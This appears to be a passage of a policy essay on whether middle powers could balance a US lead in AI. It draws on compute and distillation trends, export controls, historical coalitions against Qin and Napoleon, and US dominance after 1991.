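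By September, the American companies had presumably advanced further. Foreign governments have little way of knowing how far because, as Segal points out, most knowledge of new models' strengths and weaknesses stays inside the laboratories that build them. This is a problem for a theory in which states see a lead growing and react to it. Chinese companies may also start holding models back, which would make China look weaker than it is. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced systems.

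### Europe and computing power

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European developers six to twelve months behind the frontier in late 2025. As a rough check, Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch's index, a level that OpenAI had passed eight months earlier. That lag is close to China's, but Europe is in a weaker position to shorten it. Negele and colleagues found that Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, far below the European Union's share of world output. Europe also has expensive electricity, few of the most sought-after researchers and a small share of the world's AI investment.

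China also trails the United States in computing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. This comparison exaggerates the gap between the two countries because it leaves out Chinese giants like Alibaba.

The shortage has shown up surprisingly little in the results. Epoch estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 120 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Moonshot model came out four months later and scored only about two points lower. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it is several times too high, much of Moonshot's performance must have come from something other than raw computing power.

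### How followers keep up

Part of the explanation is published research, because followers can learn from it what works without paying for failed experiments. Another part is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is far cheaper than discovering the same abilities by trial and error.

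American companies forbid competitors to train on their models' answers, but the House committees wrote that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect them anyway. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder thought the poor hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 lent the accusation some support. One possible reason is that American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on their models' answers would have few examples of hacking to learn from.

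Distillation therefore helps followers stay close to the leader but does little to help them overtake it. It also depends on the leader selling access to its models. If American laboratories keep their strongest models internal, followers can distil only the weaker ones on sale.

Open weights matter more to middle powers than distillation does, because distillation mostly helps companies that can already train large models, and most of those outside the United States are Chinese. Any country with the hardware can run a published model, and nobody can switch it off from abroad. DW reported that Chinese companies turned to open models partly because American controls kept the best chips from them, and that they aimed for technology that was "good enough". One of these models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of CAISI's seven cost tests.

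The openness may not last. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) treats China's open models as part of an industrial strategy, and the House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who hoped to create lasting dependence on Chinese technology. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A country can keep a model it has downloaded, but it has no right to the next one, and the model it has will fall further behind the frontier unless someone updates it.

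### How the United States could pull away

Export controls limit which advanced chips China can buy. Chinese companies got round them by renting the chips in other countries. Alibaba, for example, reportedly had access to Nvidia processors in a Malaysian data centre. On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from such data centres.

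The rule could slow Chinese companies considerably. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but better American defences against distillation helped delay it, and the chip rule could push it into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the chip rule and the distillation defences as arriving together.

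Longer intervals between releases increase a company's average lag, even if each new model is no further behind when it comes out, because the company falls further behind until its next release. Suppose Moonshot's models are six months behind at release. If it releases a model every six months, its lag grows from six months to twelve between releases and averages nine. If it releases one every twelve months, its lag grows to eighteen months and averages twelve. China's overall lag would grow less, because its developers release at different times and one of them usually has a recent model.

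Chinese companies have adapted to earlier controls and may adapt to the latest one. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company said could match models about three or four times its size. But the United States is now restricting both computing power and distillation, and companies that lacked one had been able to cope by using the other.

The controls also affect countries they do not target. If the United States withdrew its models from Japan or Brazil, as it briefly did from the whole world in June 2026, a Chinese open-weight model would be the obvious substitute. Anything that holds back Moonshot and Z.ai makes that substitute worse, which raises the frontier premium for everyone else.

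### Four futures for middle powers

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at Carnegie based their four scenarios on that premium and the speed of frontier progress. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. American companies learn to block distillation and protect their secrets, chip controls hold, and the gap between American and Chinese systems grows rapidly. Washington then has the means and the motive to ration its best AI. Judging by their names, "Transform or Die" combines fast progress with a small gap, "Tiered Access" slow progress with a large gap, and "Adopt for Advantage" slow progress with a small gap.

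Carnegie wrote the scenarios as advice to individual governments. Applied to coalitions, they look roughly like this:

| Frontier progress | Frontier premium | Chances of a counterweight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | Large | Poor. Suppliers of chips and chip-making equipment can bargain for access, but perhaps not for long. |
| Fast | Small | Possible, but governments have little time to organise, and even a short lag may be dangerous. |
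| Slow | Large | Enough to deter some coercion. Technological independence is out of reach. |
| Slow | Small | Good, if governments want one. |

The prediction that slow progress produces a counterweight is really about the last row. In the third, followers stay dependent however slowly AI advances.

Suppose the best American AI adds 10 per cent to a country's output and the best open model would add 4. If the country lost access to American AI and had to switch to the open model, its output would fall by about 5.5 per cent, roughly what Germany lost in 2009 during the financial crisis. If both kinds of AI improve slowly, the threat of being cut off would be about as frightening in the tenth year as in the first, and by then more of the country's businesses would be built around the American product.

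A modest difference in ability can produce a large premium, because many jobs are worthless half done. In one of the British and American tests of Kimi K3, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. The gap was wider in completed attacks. Kimi K3 finished only one of ten attempts, while the best publicly available American models finished six or seven.

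A slow transition could give the dependent countries time to build their own alternative, but while they still have access to American AI, that alternative would be expensive and worse than what they already use. Several governments would have to keep paying for it for years, as insurance against a threat that might never come.

Slow progress prolongs the leverage of countries that make chips or chip-making equipment, so the third row of the table still includes a limited form of deterrence. Carnegie considers such chokepoints valuable in almost every future.

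Late 2026 does not look much like any version of a slow transition. Epoch's frontier trend since September 2024 is more than twice as steep as the trend for models without reasoning. The premium has been fairly small, at least for released models, but the new American measures should increase it. If they work, the world will move towards Chokepoint World, where a counterweight is least likely.

### Having a model and using it

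A country's lag in models may also differ from its lag in power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power mainly by spreading across a whole economy. In his account, the countries that gain most are those with enough ordinary engineers to put the technology to work in many industries, whether or not they invented it.

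Ding's main example is the late nineteenth century. Germany led in important new fields such as chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy because it was better at spreading machine tools and mass-production methods through its factories. In the 1980s, many Americans expected Japan to overtake them because it dominated consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry. Ding argues that Japan never did because the United States was better at spreading computing through the rest of its economy.

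If AI follows the same pattern, a lag of a few months in models may matter less than a difference of several years in adoption. Suppose it takes the American armed forces five years to put a new model into general use and the Chinese forces three. Even with Chinese models six months behind, China's forces would then be using AI about 18 months more advanced than America's.

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) advise middle powers to compete on adoption by adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This is good advice for getting richer, but it has a serious weakness as a way to build a counterweight, because the country that adopts American AI most thoroughly has the most to lose when Washington withdraws it. Europe also has no obvious advantage in adoption, and Negele and colleagues thought it was probably somewhat behind the United States.

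The problem is harder for armies. A ministry of defence cannot safely build its command systems on a model in another country's data centre, so it needs either a domestic model or an open one that it runs itself. Running one takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the precision CAISI used for GLM-5.2, a single copy would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, and an army would need many copies. The chips are designed in America and subject to US export controls. The army would also need drones, sensors and people trained to use them.

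If AI progresses slowly, countries lose less by adopting or copying it late, and a well-organised follower has a chance to overtake a careless leader. Adoption is therefore one of the better reasons to think a slow transition would favour a counterweight, provided the followers have access to models worth adopting.

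## Coalitions against Qin and against Napoleon

States gain little from keeping up with a leader if they will not act together. The Chinese state of Qin conquered six rivals between 230 and 221 BC, although their combined strength had exceeded its own until about a generation earlier. France broke up one coalition after another from 1792, first under its revolutionary governments and then under Napoleon, but lost to the last two in 1814 and 1815. In both cases, the threatened states had for many years had the means to stop the strongest one, so the cases test whether states will recognise a common threat and combine in time, which are the last two links in the prediction.

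### Leaving the fighting to others

States threatened by a would-be hegemon face a collective action problem. If a coalition succeeds in resisting it, every threatened state stays independent, including those that did not fight. Each state would therefore prefer to leave the fighting to the others, and if they all act on that preference, nobody fights.

Suppose a hegemon threatens six states, any four of which could stop it together. Each state values its independence at 10 and would lose 4 by fighting. A coalition of four would lose 16 in total and preserve independence worth 60 across the six states. But a single state gains by joining only if exactly three others fight. If fewer do, it loses 4 and its independence as well, and if more do, the others would have stopped the hegemon without it. Joining is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that exactly three others fight is above 40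 per cent. If each of the other five independently has a 50 per cent chance of fighting, that chance is 31 per cent. Any other probability, if it is the same for all five, still leaves it below 35 per cent.

If an outsider pays half the cost of fighting, the chance needed to justify joining falls to 20 per cent, so joining makes sense. A treaty naming the four members would also help, as long as each trusted the other three to take part.

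Real coalitions face further obstacles, and *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) describes several of them. Governments may disagree about which power is the most dangerous. States far from the hegemon can leave its neighbours to oppose it, and the hegemon can pay some states to stay out. A state could instead copy the hegemon's reforms, but people who profit from the old arrangements will resist.

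### Six states against Qin

Ancient China was a system of independent states with armies, borders and envoys. The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), dates this system from 656 BC, when an alliance led by Qi checked the southern state of Chu. Balancing worked fairly well for the next three centuries. Jin checked Chu in 632, and in the middle of the fourth century Qi twice defeated Wei after Wei invaded its neighbours.

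Qin was then a weak state in the far west. From 356 BC, its minister Shang Yang introduced reforms that extended government control to individual households. Qin replaced aristocrats with officials chosen on merit, granted land to registered men and taxed most of what they produced above subsistence. It introduced universal conscription, rewarded victorious soldiers with land and honours, and punished deserters with torture or death. Other states, especially Wei, had tried similar measures, but Qin applied them more thoroughly. Qin started 7 per cent of the wars involving great powers before the reforms and 54 per cent (51 out of 95) afterwards.

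By the 320s BC, strategists were urging the weaker states to unite against Qin, a policy known as *hezong*. Few governments followed it for long. Hui counts 51 Qin wars of expansion and only eight allied responses. Three of the eight alliances defeated Qin, which is a good record against a state that won 50 of its 56 great-power wars in the period. This record may overstate what coalitions could do, since states were probably more willing to join when Qin looked beatable.

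The main obstacle was that the six wanted each other's land. They attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded while they were busy. The diplomat Zhang Yi told the king of Qin that an alliance among them was unworkable because "even blood brothers fight over money".

Qin also made separate deals, which it did not always honour. In 312 BC, it faced an alliance between Qi and Chu, both stronger than Qin. Qin's king offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only six *li*. The king of Chu retaliated with two badly planned campaigns. Both failed, and Chu lost two cities and 600 *li* of territory while Qi looked on.

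For decades, it was unclear that Qin was the state to fear. Qi had been the strongest since 341 BC, and Qin did not catch up until 288. Four years later, a coalition crushed Qi. The states had successfully balanced against a leading power, but they had also removed the strongest obstacle to Qin.

After 284, the danger from Qin was obvious, but Zhao, the one rival that had not yet suffered a serious defeat, still put its own interests first. It had modernised its cavalry in 307 and used it to conquer a smaller neighbour. In 279, it agreed to a truce that freed Qin to seize the western half of Chu. Qin attacked Zhao in 262. Zhao held out for two years, but then Qin bribed officials at Zhao's court to get their best general dismissed, and Zhao suffered a crushing defeat.

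By 257 BC, Qin held about half the territory in the system, and Hui thinks the other six states together could no longer match it. Davidson's model has the same threshold, although Qin crossed it by conquest. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through these decades, thought the other states had no good option. Those that submitted to Qin lost land until they had none, and those that kept rescuing weak neighbours wore out their own armies.

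The rivals had one more success in 247, when an alliance under a general from Wei drove Qin back to the Yellow River. It was the only alliance against Qin that had a single commander. Qin bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, the king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Qin began its final campaigns in 236 and bribed officials in the remaining states to prevent a last-minute alliance. Han fell in 230, followed by Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and finally Qi.

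All six states had copied parts of Qin's programme or had reformed before Qin did. These reforms did not save them, because all but Zhao had suffered heavy defeats by 284 and lacked the means to start again. Qin made recovery harder by killing defeated soldiers en masse, following a policy of attacking "not only territory but also people".

### The coalitions against France

France changed the scale of European war in August 1793 by ordering the *levée en masse*, a mobilisation of the whole nation. The monarchies opposing it relied on smaller professional armies, which were expensive to replace, while France could conscript more men after a defeat. France also promoted officers, including Napoleon, on merit.

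The continental powers fought France repeatedly and dropped out repeatedly:

| Peace or withdrawal | State | What had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1795 | Prussia | Costly fighting near the Rhine, and competition over Poland |
| 1795 | Spain | French invasion |
| 1797 | Austria | Defeats in northern Italy |
| 1799–1800 | Russia | Tsar Paul quarrelled with his allies |
| 1801 | Austria | Defeats at Marengo and Hohenlinden |
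| 1805 | Austria | Defeats at Ulm and Austerlitz |
| 1807 | Prussia and Russia | Defeats at Jena and Friedland |
| 1809 | Austria | Defeat at Wagram |

Scholars disagree about whether European states were balancing against Napoleon at all. The political scientists Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo argued that from 1798 to 1813 most states avoided confronting France, accepted rewards from it or sided with it, and that they combined effectively only after Napoleon's failed invasion of Russia. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, answered that states usually made peace because they had lost battles, not because they hoped to gain, and fought again when they could. By his count, Austria spent 13 years at war with France, Russia 13 and a half, and Britain 22.

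Whiteneck's account fits Austria well but Prussia badly. Prussia stayed neutral for eleven years, including in 1805, when Napoleon beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz. It went to war the next year, when Austria could no longer help and the Russian army was still far away, and lost most of its army within weeks. Fighting alongside Austria in 1805 would also have been risky, but it would probably not have turned out worse.

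Britain did more than any other state to overcome the collective action problem. It gave its allies £9.5 million in subsidies between 1793 and 1802 and £23.25 million over the next ten years. From 1808, it also kept an army fighting in Spain and Portugal. Whiteneck represents the effect with a simple game between France and a state such as Austria. France can offer rewards or threaten punishment, and Austria can join the coalition or stay out. The numbers rank the outcomes for Austria, with 4 the best:

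| Austria's choice | France offers rewards | France threatens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay out, without British leadership | 3 | 2 |
| Join, without British leadership | 4 | 1 |
| Stay out, with British leadership | 3 | 1 |
| Join, with British leadership | 2 | 4 |

In both versions of the game, France does better by threatening, whatever Austria does. Once threatened, Austria prefers to join the coalition if it has British help and to stay out otherwise. The game shows why promises of help were not enough, since Austria's ranking of its options changes only if the money and troops arrive. But Whiteneck chose the rankings to fit his reading of the history, so they are not independent evidence for it. Austria lost in both 1805 and 1809 despite having British money.

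### What changed by 1813

Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 with about 600,000 men, half of them from his allies, and lost most of his army. Prussia changed sides in March 1813. Austria waited until August, and several of Napoleon's German allies followed in the autumn. In *Collections*, the historian Bret Devereaux describes how weaker states that have backed a seemingly unstoppable power can all turn on it at once if it stumbles.

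The allies also cooperated better than before. Each of their three main armies in Germany contained troops from more than one state, which made it hard for any government to withdraw on its own. Their commanders agreed to retreat when they met Napoleon himself and attack his subordinates instead. In October, the armies converged on him at Leipzig and won the largest battle of the wars. The following March, in the Treaty of Chaumont, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and to make no separate peace. The second promise prohibited the kind of deal Qin had used to split Chu from Qi.

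By then, France's enemies had copied many of its methods. After Jena, Napoleon limited the Prussian army to 42,000 men. Reformers under Gerhard von Scharnhorst opened the officer corps to commoners, combined infantry, cavalry and artillery in larger formations as the French did, and trained extra recruits in short rotations to build a reserve. In 1813, Prussia extended conscription and raised a large militia, which gave it more than 250,000 men by August.

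Prussia trained staff officers to plan campaigns and attached them to its generals, so that a commander without Napoleon's talent could handle a very large army. Austria had also raised a militia and reorganised its army into French-style corps, but too late to win in 1809.

France mobilised its population in 1793, and other states could see how it was done, but Prussia took almost 20 years to copy it. The obstacle was political. By arming peasants and letting commoners command them, Prussia's king would give up part of the social order he was fighting to protect, and he accepted that only after losing about half his territory.

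### Time, alarm and recovery

The Chinese states had 135 years to stop Qin, from the start of Shang Yang's reforms to the fall of Qi, while the struggle against France took 23. But Qin became the obvious threat only after 72 of those years, and 27 years later it was too strong for the other six states combined. Only during those 27 years, a fifth of the total, could the states both recognize the threat and defeat it together.

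Qin's slow rise may even have helped it avoid resistance. Hui argues that Qin's reforms did not look very alarming because they improved on familiar ones, whereas the French Revolution provoked stronger resistance because it openly threatened every monarchy in Europe. If so, a slow transition to superintelligence could give other states more time to form a coalition but less reason to form one, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

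Fear of the stronger state was not enough to keep its rivals united either. Zhao made its truce with Qin five years after the danger had become plain, and the European monarchies feared France from the beginning but could not hold their early coalitions together. Copying foreign military methods also had mixed results. It made Prussia a useful ally in 1813, but Zhao used its new cavalry mostly against a smaller neighbour.

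A more important difference was that Napoleon's victims could recover. Austria lost four wars against France and still joined the coalition that won. Hui argues that this was partly because Napoleon needed defeated states to supply soldiers for his next war, so he could not slaughter their armies as Qin did. Qin raised 600,000 men from its own population to conquer Chu, when all the Chinese states together may have had fewer people than France had in 1800. Qin also had officials able to govern what it conquered, while Napoleon's occupation of Spain led to a guerrilla war.

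This fits Hui's wider comparison of China and early modern Europe. Before the French Revolution, the strongest European kings hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold public offices because this was quicker than building an efficient state. They got large armies for a few years, then nearly went bankrupt. In Hui's account, Europe stayed divided for centuries partly because the rulers who tried to dominate it were too badly organised to conquer it.

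Hui gives little weight to geography because mountains and great rivers also separated the Chinese states. That is a fair point about the continental powers, but less so about Britain. Hui does count Britain's public credit as a major reason for Napoleon's failure, but that credit lasted through 22 years of war because Napoleon could not get an army across the Channel. None of Qin's rivals had a rich ally that Qin could not reach.

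A coalition against a leader in AI might also need members that could recover after losing access to the leader's technology, and at least one rich member that the leader could not cut off. China is the only obvious candidate for that role, but its territorial disputes would make it a less trusted ally than Britain was, since Britain wanted no territory on the continent.

### How often balancing succeeds

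Balance-of-power theory grew mainly out of European history, where no state conquered all the others. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007), Wohlforth, Little and seven colleagues, including Hui, looked for cases elsewhere. They also wrote a book, edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, that covers the Assyrian empire and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, the Chinese states, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

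The study separates what states did from how the system turned out. A system counts as balanced if it has two or more leading powers, and as dominated if one state has political and military control over most of it. By this definition, Rome dominated its system even though it never conquered the Parthians or most of the Germans. An alliance counts as balancing only if it aims to check a potential hegemon, and a state that joins the hegemon against a local enemy is bandwagoning. Copying the leader's methods to compete with it counts as internal balancing.

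The distinction matters because a system can stay divided for reasons unrelated to balancing, such as poor roads or an empire that cannot govern distant provinces. Balancing can also fail, as it did against Rome, which beat a coalition of Samnites, Etruscans and Gauls in a war that ended in 290 BC, and then beat Pyrrhus of Epirus, whom the Greek cities of southern Italy had asked for help.

Kaufman and colleagues report that in the book's case studies, the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They also compared the cases with a larger dataset covering most of known international history. According to a reader's online summary, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), balancing played a role only about half the time overall.

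That is strong evidence against a universal law, but a poor estimate of the odds of any particular coalition. The book tallies how many powers led each system by decade, so a single empire that lasts 300 years contributes 30 data points. Most of the systems were also agricultural. Conquering farmland and its workers made a state richer and stronger, so each victory made the next easier. Conquest destroys much of what makes a modern economy valuable, although a state with superintelligence might not need to conquer anyone to become dominant.

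Defenders of balance-of-power theory can cite Kenneth Waltz, its most influential modern exponent, who wrote that a disrupted balance will be restored "in one way or another". China fits this claim poorly, because although Qin's dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, only 15 years after unification, the Han dynasty soon rebuilt the empire. The theory also doesn't predict when balance will return, so it is of little use to states trying to survive in the meantime.

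Defenders of balance-of-power theory can also reply by weakening its claims. The political scientist Daniel Nexon, in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, concluded that the evidence in the 2007 book and three others ruled out the stronger versions. A weak version might survive, in which competition pushes states towards balancing but doesn't guarantee a balanced system. Nexon doubted that this version was distinctive, since rival theories also expect states to care about relative power. Stephen Walt's version holds that states balance against threats rather than power as such. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (Walt, 2026), he argued that nobody should be surprised by the world's reaction to Donald Trump's threats. His version explains why Qin's neighbours worried more about each other for so long, but it predicts a coalition only if the strongest state behaves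 badly enough for others to see it as a threat.

The most useful reply limits the theory to certain kinds of hegemon. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) found that over the last five centuries, European states often formed coalitions against a dominant land power but much less often against the leading sea power. The more sea power one state held, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it became, and other states were more likely to ally with it than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want their rivals' territory.

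Qin and Napoleonic France were land powers, whereas oceans separate the United States from most other great powers. An American lead in AI would probably resemble sea power as long as American companies mainly wanted customers. It would more closely resemble Napoleon's army if the US government used it to threaten other governments' survival, but by then it might be too late to form a coalition.

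## The United States after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States no longer had a rival of comparable strength. Many scholars expected other powers to combine against it, as European states had eventually combined against Napoleon, but no such coalition formed. This is the closest precedent for the prediction about AI because the leading state and most of the possible coalition members are the same.

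### A balance that did not return

In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), Waltz predicted that other powers, alone or together, would balance American power. He thought that Japan, China and either Germany or a West European state might become great powers. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he argued that American dominance should be brief, because dominant states weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and because weaker states worry about what a dominant state will do next, however moderately it behaves. He thought a balance was already starting to return.

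Instead, the gap widened. Between 1990 and 1998, the American economy grew by 27 per cent, the European Union's by 15 and Japan's by 9, according to *America Unrivaled* (Ikenberry, 2002). In a chapter of that book, Wohlforth calculated that the United States accounted for 43 per cent of the output of the world's seven strongest states and 55 per cent of their military spending. That military spending took only 3 to 4 per cent of American output. The political scientist T. V. Paul put the American share of world military spending in 2004–05 at 47 per cent. America's alliances also survived. NATO took in new members, and Japan deepened its military ties with Washington. Russia and China signed a friendship treaty in 2001 but did not promise to defend each other.

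The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, as it did in 2001. Just after the November 2024 election, Walt noted in The Ideas Letter's *Is the United States in Decline?* that the country spent more on defence than the next eight countries combined and more than twice as much as China. The biggest change since 2001 is that China has replaced Japan, an American ally, as the second-largest economy at market exchange rates. China now produces about two-thirds as much as the United States.

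Some scholars think that figure overstates China's strength. According to Layne, in *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, Michael Beckley multiplies a country's total output by its output per person, on the grounds that poor, populous countries use much of their output to feed and police their people. That would give China about a tenth of America's strength, but it would also give Switzerland more than a third of China's, which is hard to believe. Brooks and Wohlforth took a middle position in 2016, placing China above every other major power but far below the United States. Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, disputed their later claim that American dominance was continuing, and Toft (2025) thinks that dominance is probably eroding.

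If Toft is right, Waltz may yet prove partly right. China has grown into a rival largely through its own efforts, which is internal balancing, but other powers have still not formed a coalition against the United States. Christopher Layne, who had made the same prediction as Waltz in 1993, conceded in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) that they had both been wrong. He thought they had overlooked how many reasons other powers had to side with the United States, as well as the internal problems of Russia, China, Germany and Japan. He also thought they had missed that an established hegemon is harder to balance against than a rising one.

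### Too strong to oppose

In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) expected American dominance to last. In his later chapter for Ikenberry's book, he explained that beyond a certain concentration of power, opposing the strongest state becomes "prohibitively costly". A growing lead gives other states more reason to combine until it reaches that threshold, after which further growth makes them less likely to try. The first government to organise a coalition would also attract American hostility before it had any partners to protect it.

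He thought the United States was well past the threshold. Napoleon's France had crossed it for a few years with a much smaller share of the power in its international system. Earlier leading powers had been strong either on land or at sea, so rivals could compete where the leader was weak, but the United States led in both. Its dominance was already the status quo, so a coalition would have to overturn an existing order instead of defending one.

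In a simple model, a slower transition lengthens the period in which balancing against the United States is worthwhile. Let *x* be the American lead on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the harm that others could avoid by stopping the United States is *x*, and their chance of stopping it is 1 − *x*. The expected benefit of balancing is then *x*(1 − *x*). If this benefit must exceed 0.2 to justify balancing, the lead must be between about 0.28 and 0.72. A lead passes through that range in four and a half years if it grows by 0.1 a year, and in 22 years if it grows by 0.02 a year.

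If Wohlforth's explanation is correct, a slow transition helps a coalition to form, provided the United States starts below the upper limit. If it starts above the limit, a slow transition helps only if the countries behind it close part of the gap in the meantime. Brooks and Wohlforth thought that closing the gap had become harder, because turning economic strength into modern military strength takes far more technical skill than it used to. China also started from a lower technological level than earlier challengers. Advanced AI might supply some of the missing skill, though the United States would have AI too.

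### Nearer dangers

In his chapter of *America Unrivaled*, Walt argued that no coalition had formed against the United States because states respond to threats rather than to power alone. In his view, the threat a state poses depends on its power, distance, offensive weapons and apparent intentions. He pointed out that after the Second World War the United States had nearly half of the world's economy and the only atomic bombs, yet most major powers did not ally against it. The Soviet Union was weaker, but its army was already in the middle of Europe.

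The United States continued to benefit from its distance from the other major powers after 1991. Those powers are all in or around Eurasia, so they have more territorial disputes with each other than with a country across an ocean. If Japan armed itself to resist American pressure, for example, China and South Korea would probably be alarmed long before the United States was. Layne reports that Beckley similarly expects America's potential rivals to fight each other sooner than unite against it.

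The rise of China provides a rough test of these two explanations. If American strength had been the main obstacle, China's neighbours should have become more willing to join China as its power gap with the United States narrowed. Japan, India and Australia instead moved closer to the United States for most of that period. This supports Walt, although a defender of the threshold explanation could reply that the gap was still too large.

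Walt's explanation gives less support to the prediction about AI. Japan would still be near China in a slow transition. The problem may even get worse, because the diffusion that lets China keep up with the United States also gives better weapons to the country Japan fears most. The spread of capability, the second link in the chain, would then weaken the fourth, in which states come to see the leader as a common threat.

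Layne objected that it is dangerous to judge a hegemon by its intentions. Among several great powers, a state that misjudges a rival can still find allies to stop that rival. When one state is far stronger than the rest, nobody may be able to correct the mistake. This objection would be much stronger against a state with superintelligence than against the United States of 2006. But it concerns what governments ought to fear, and most of them had not acted on it in the previous 15 years.

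### A hegemon with rules

In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry (1998) argued that the United States had made its power tolerable by tying itself to institutions such as NATO, which limited its ability to threaten or abandon its allies. Its open political system also let foreign governments watch policy develop and lobby to change it. In his view, both gave other countries less reason to form a coalition against the United States.

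Walt doubted that these ties would hold without the Soviet threat that had produced them. By 2001, the United States had rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the treaty banning nuclear tests and the International Criminal Court. It also chose not to fight in Afghanistan through NATO. One American official explained that the fewer people it relied on, "the fewer permissions you have to get". The alliances survived, which suggests either that Ikenberry's institutions were sturdier than Walt thought or that the allies stayed for other reasons.

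One such reason was fear that the Americans would leave. In his introduction to *America Unrivaled*, Ikenberry quotes the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, who thought that many European and Asian governments worried less about American domination than about the United States drifting away. A similar fear could keep countries loyal to an AI leader, since a government that relies on American models may try harder to please Washington when it fears losing access to them.

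If institutions explain why no coalition formed against the United States after 1991, a slow transition to advanced AI could either hinder or help one. It would give Washington and its allies time to agree on rules for access to the best models. If the rules were good, most allies would see little need for a counterweight, but they would be relying on the United States to keep those rules after AI had reduced its need for allies. A slow transition would also give Washington more time to break its promises while other countries could still react, and if it did break them, the slow pace would help a coalition form.

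### Iraq and "soft balancing"

The largest diplomatic opposition to American power came over Iraq. In November 2002, the United Nations Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. The United States and Britain later sought a second resolution to clear the way for war. France, Germany and Russia opposed it, and France threatened a veto. The Americans and British dropped the resolution and invaded in March 2003, and none of the three opponents sent troops to defend Iraq.

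In *Soft Balancing against the United States*, Pape (2005) treated this kind of resistance as an early stage of balancing. States were using international institutions, economic policy and diplomacy to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies without challenging American forces. He warned that they might form military coalitions if the United States kept starting preventive wars. Paul agreed that this was balancing but thought the major powers would stick to diplomacy as long as they did not fear for their sovereignty. *America as European Hegemon*, an article in The National Interest, described France and Germany as developing new habits of cooperation with Russia and China.

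Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, replied that states often obstruct the United States for ordinary reasons, such as economic interests, regional security, domestic politics or a sincere objection to the policy. An action counts as balancing only if the state would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful. Brooks and Wohlforth examined the opposition to the Iraq war, Russia's nuclear assistance to Iran, its partnerships with China and India, and European military cooperation. They found no evidence that concern about American power had driven any of these. They added that allies had behaved at least as badly in the 1960s, when France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of gold from the US Treasury.

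Brooks and Wohlforth's test is hard to apply to Iraq, because a weaker United States could not have invaded over the objections of three major powers, and there would have been no war to oppose. Still, domestic politics clearly mattered in at least one case, since Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, had won re-election in 2002 campaigning against the war. Later events also support their view, because the habits of cooperation with Russia did not last. France rejoined NATO's military command in 2009, and both France and Germany armed Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

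Whatever its motives, the opposition to the 2003 invasion of Iraq was not a counterweight, because it did not stop the war. Turkey disrupted the American plan more than any United Nations vote did. Its parliament refused to let American troops invade from Turkish territory, so they had to go through Kuwait. With AI too, a coalition would put more pressure on the United States by withholding something it needs than by condemning its policy.

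### At war for 13 years out of 22

*Unrest Assured*, Monteiro's article from the winter of 2011–12, gives some support to the view that a state nobody can resist will abuse its position. Between the end of the Cold War and 2011, the United States was at war for 13 years out of 22. It fought Iraq in 1991, Serbia over Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq again from 2003. Those two decades made up less than 10 per cent of American history but more than 25 per cent of the country's total time at war.

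Monteiro compared this record with those of earlier great powers, counting each year in the life of each power separately:

| Period | Great powers | Share of their years spent at war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1816–1945 | Up to eight at a time | 18% |
| 1946–1989 | United States and Soviet Union | 16% |
| 1990–2011 | United States | 59% |

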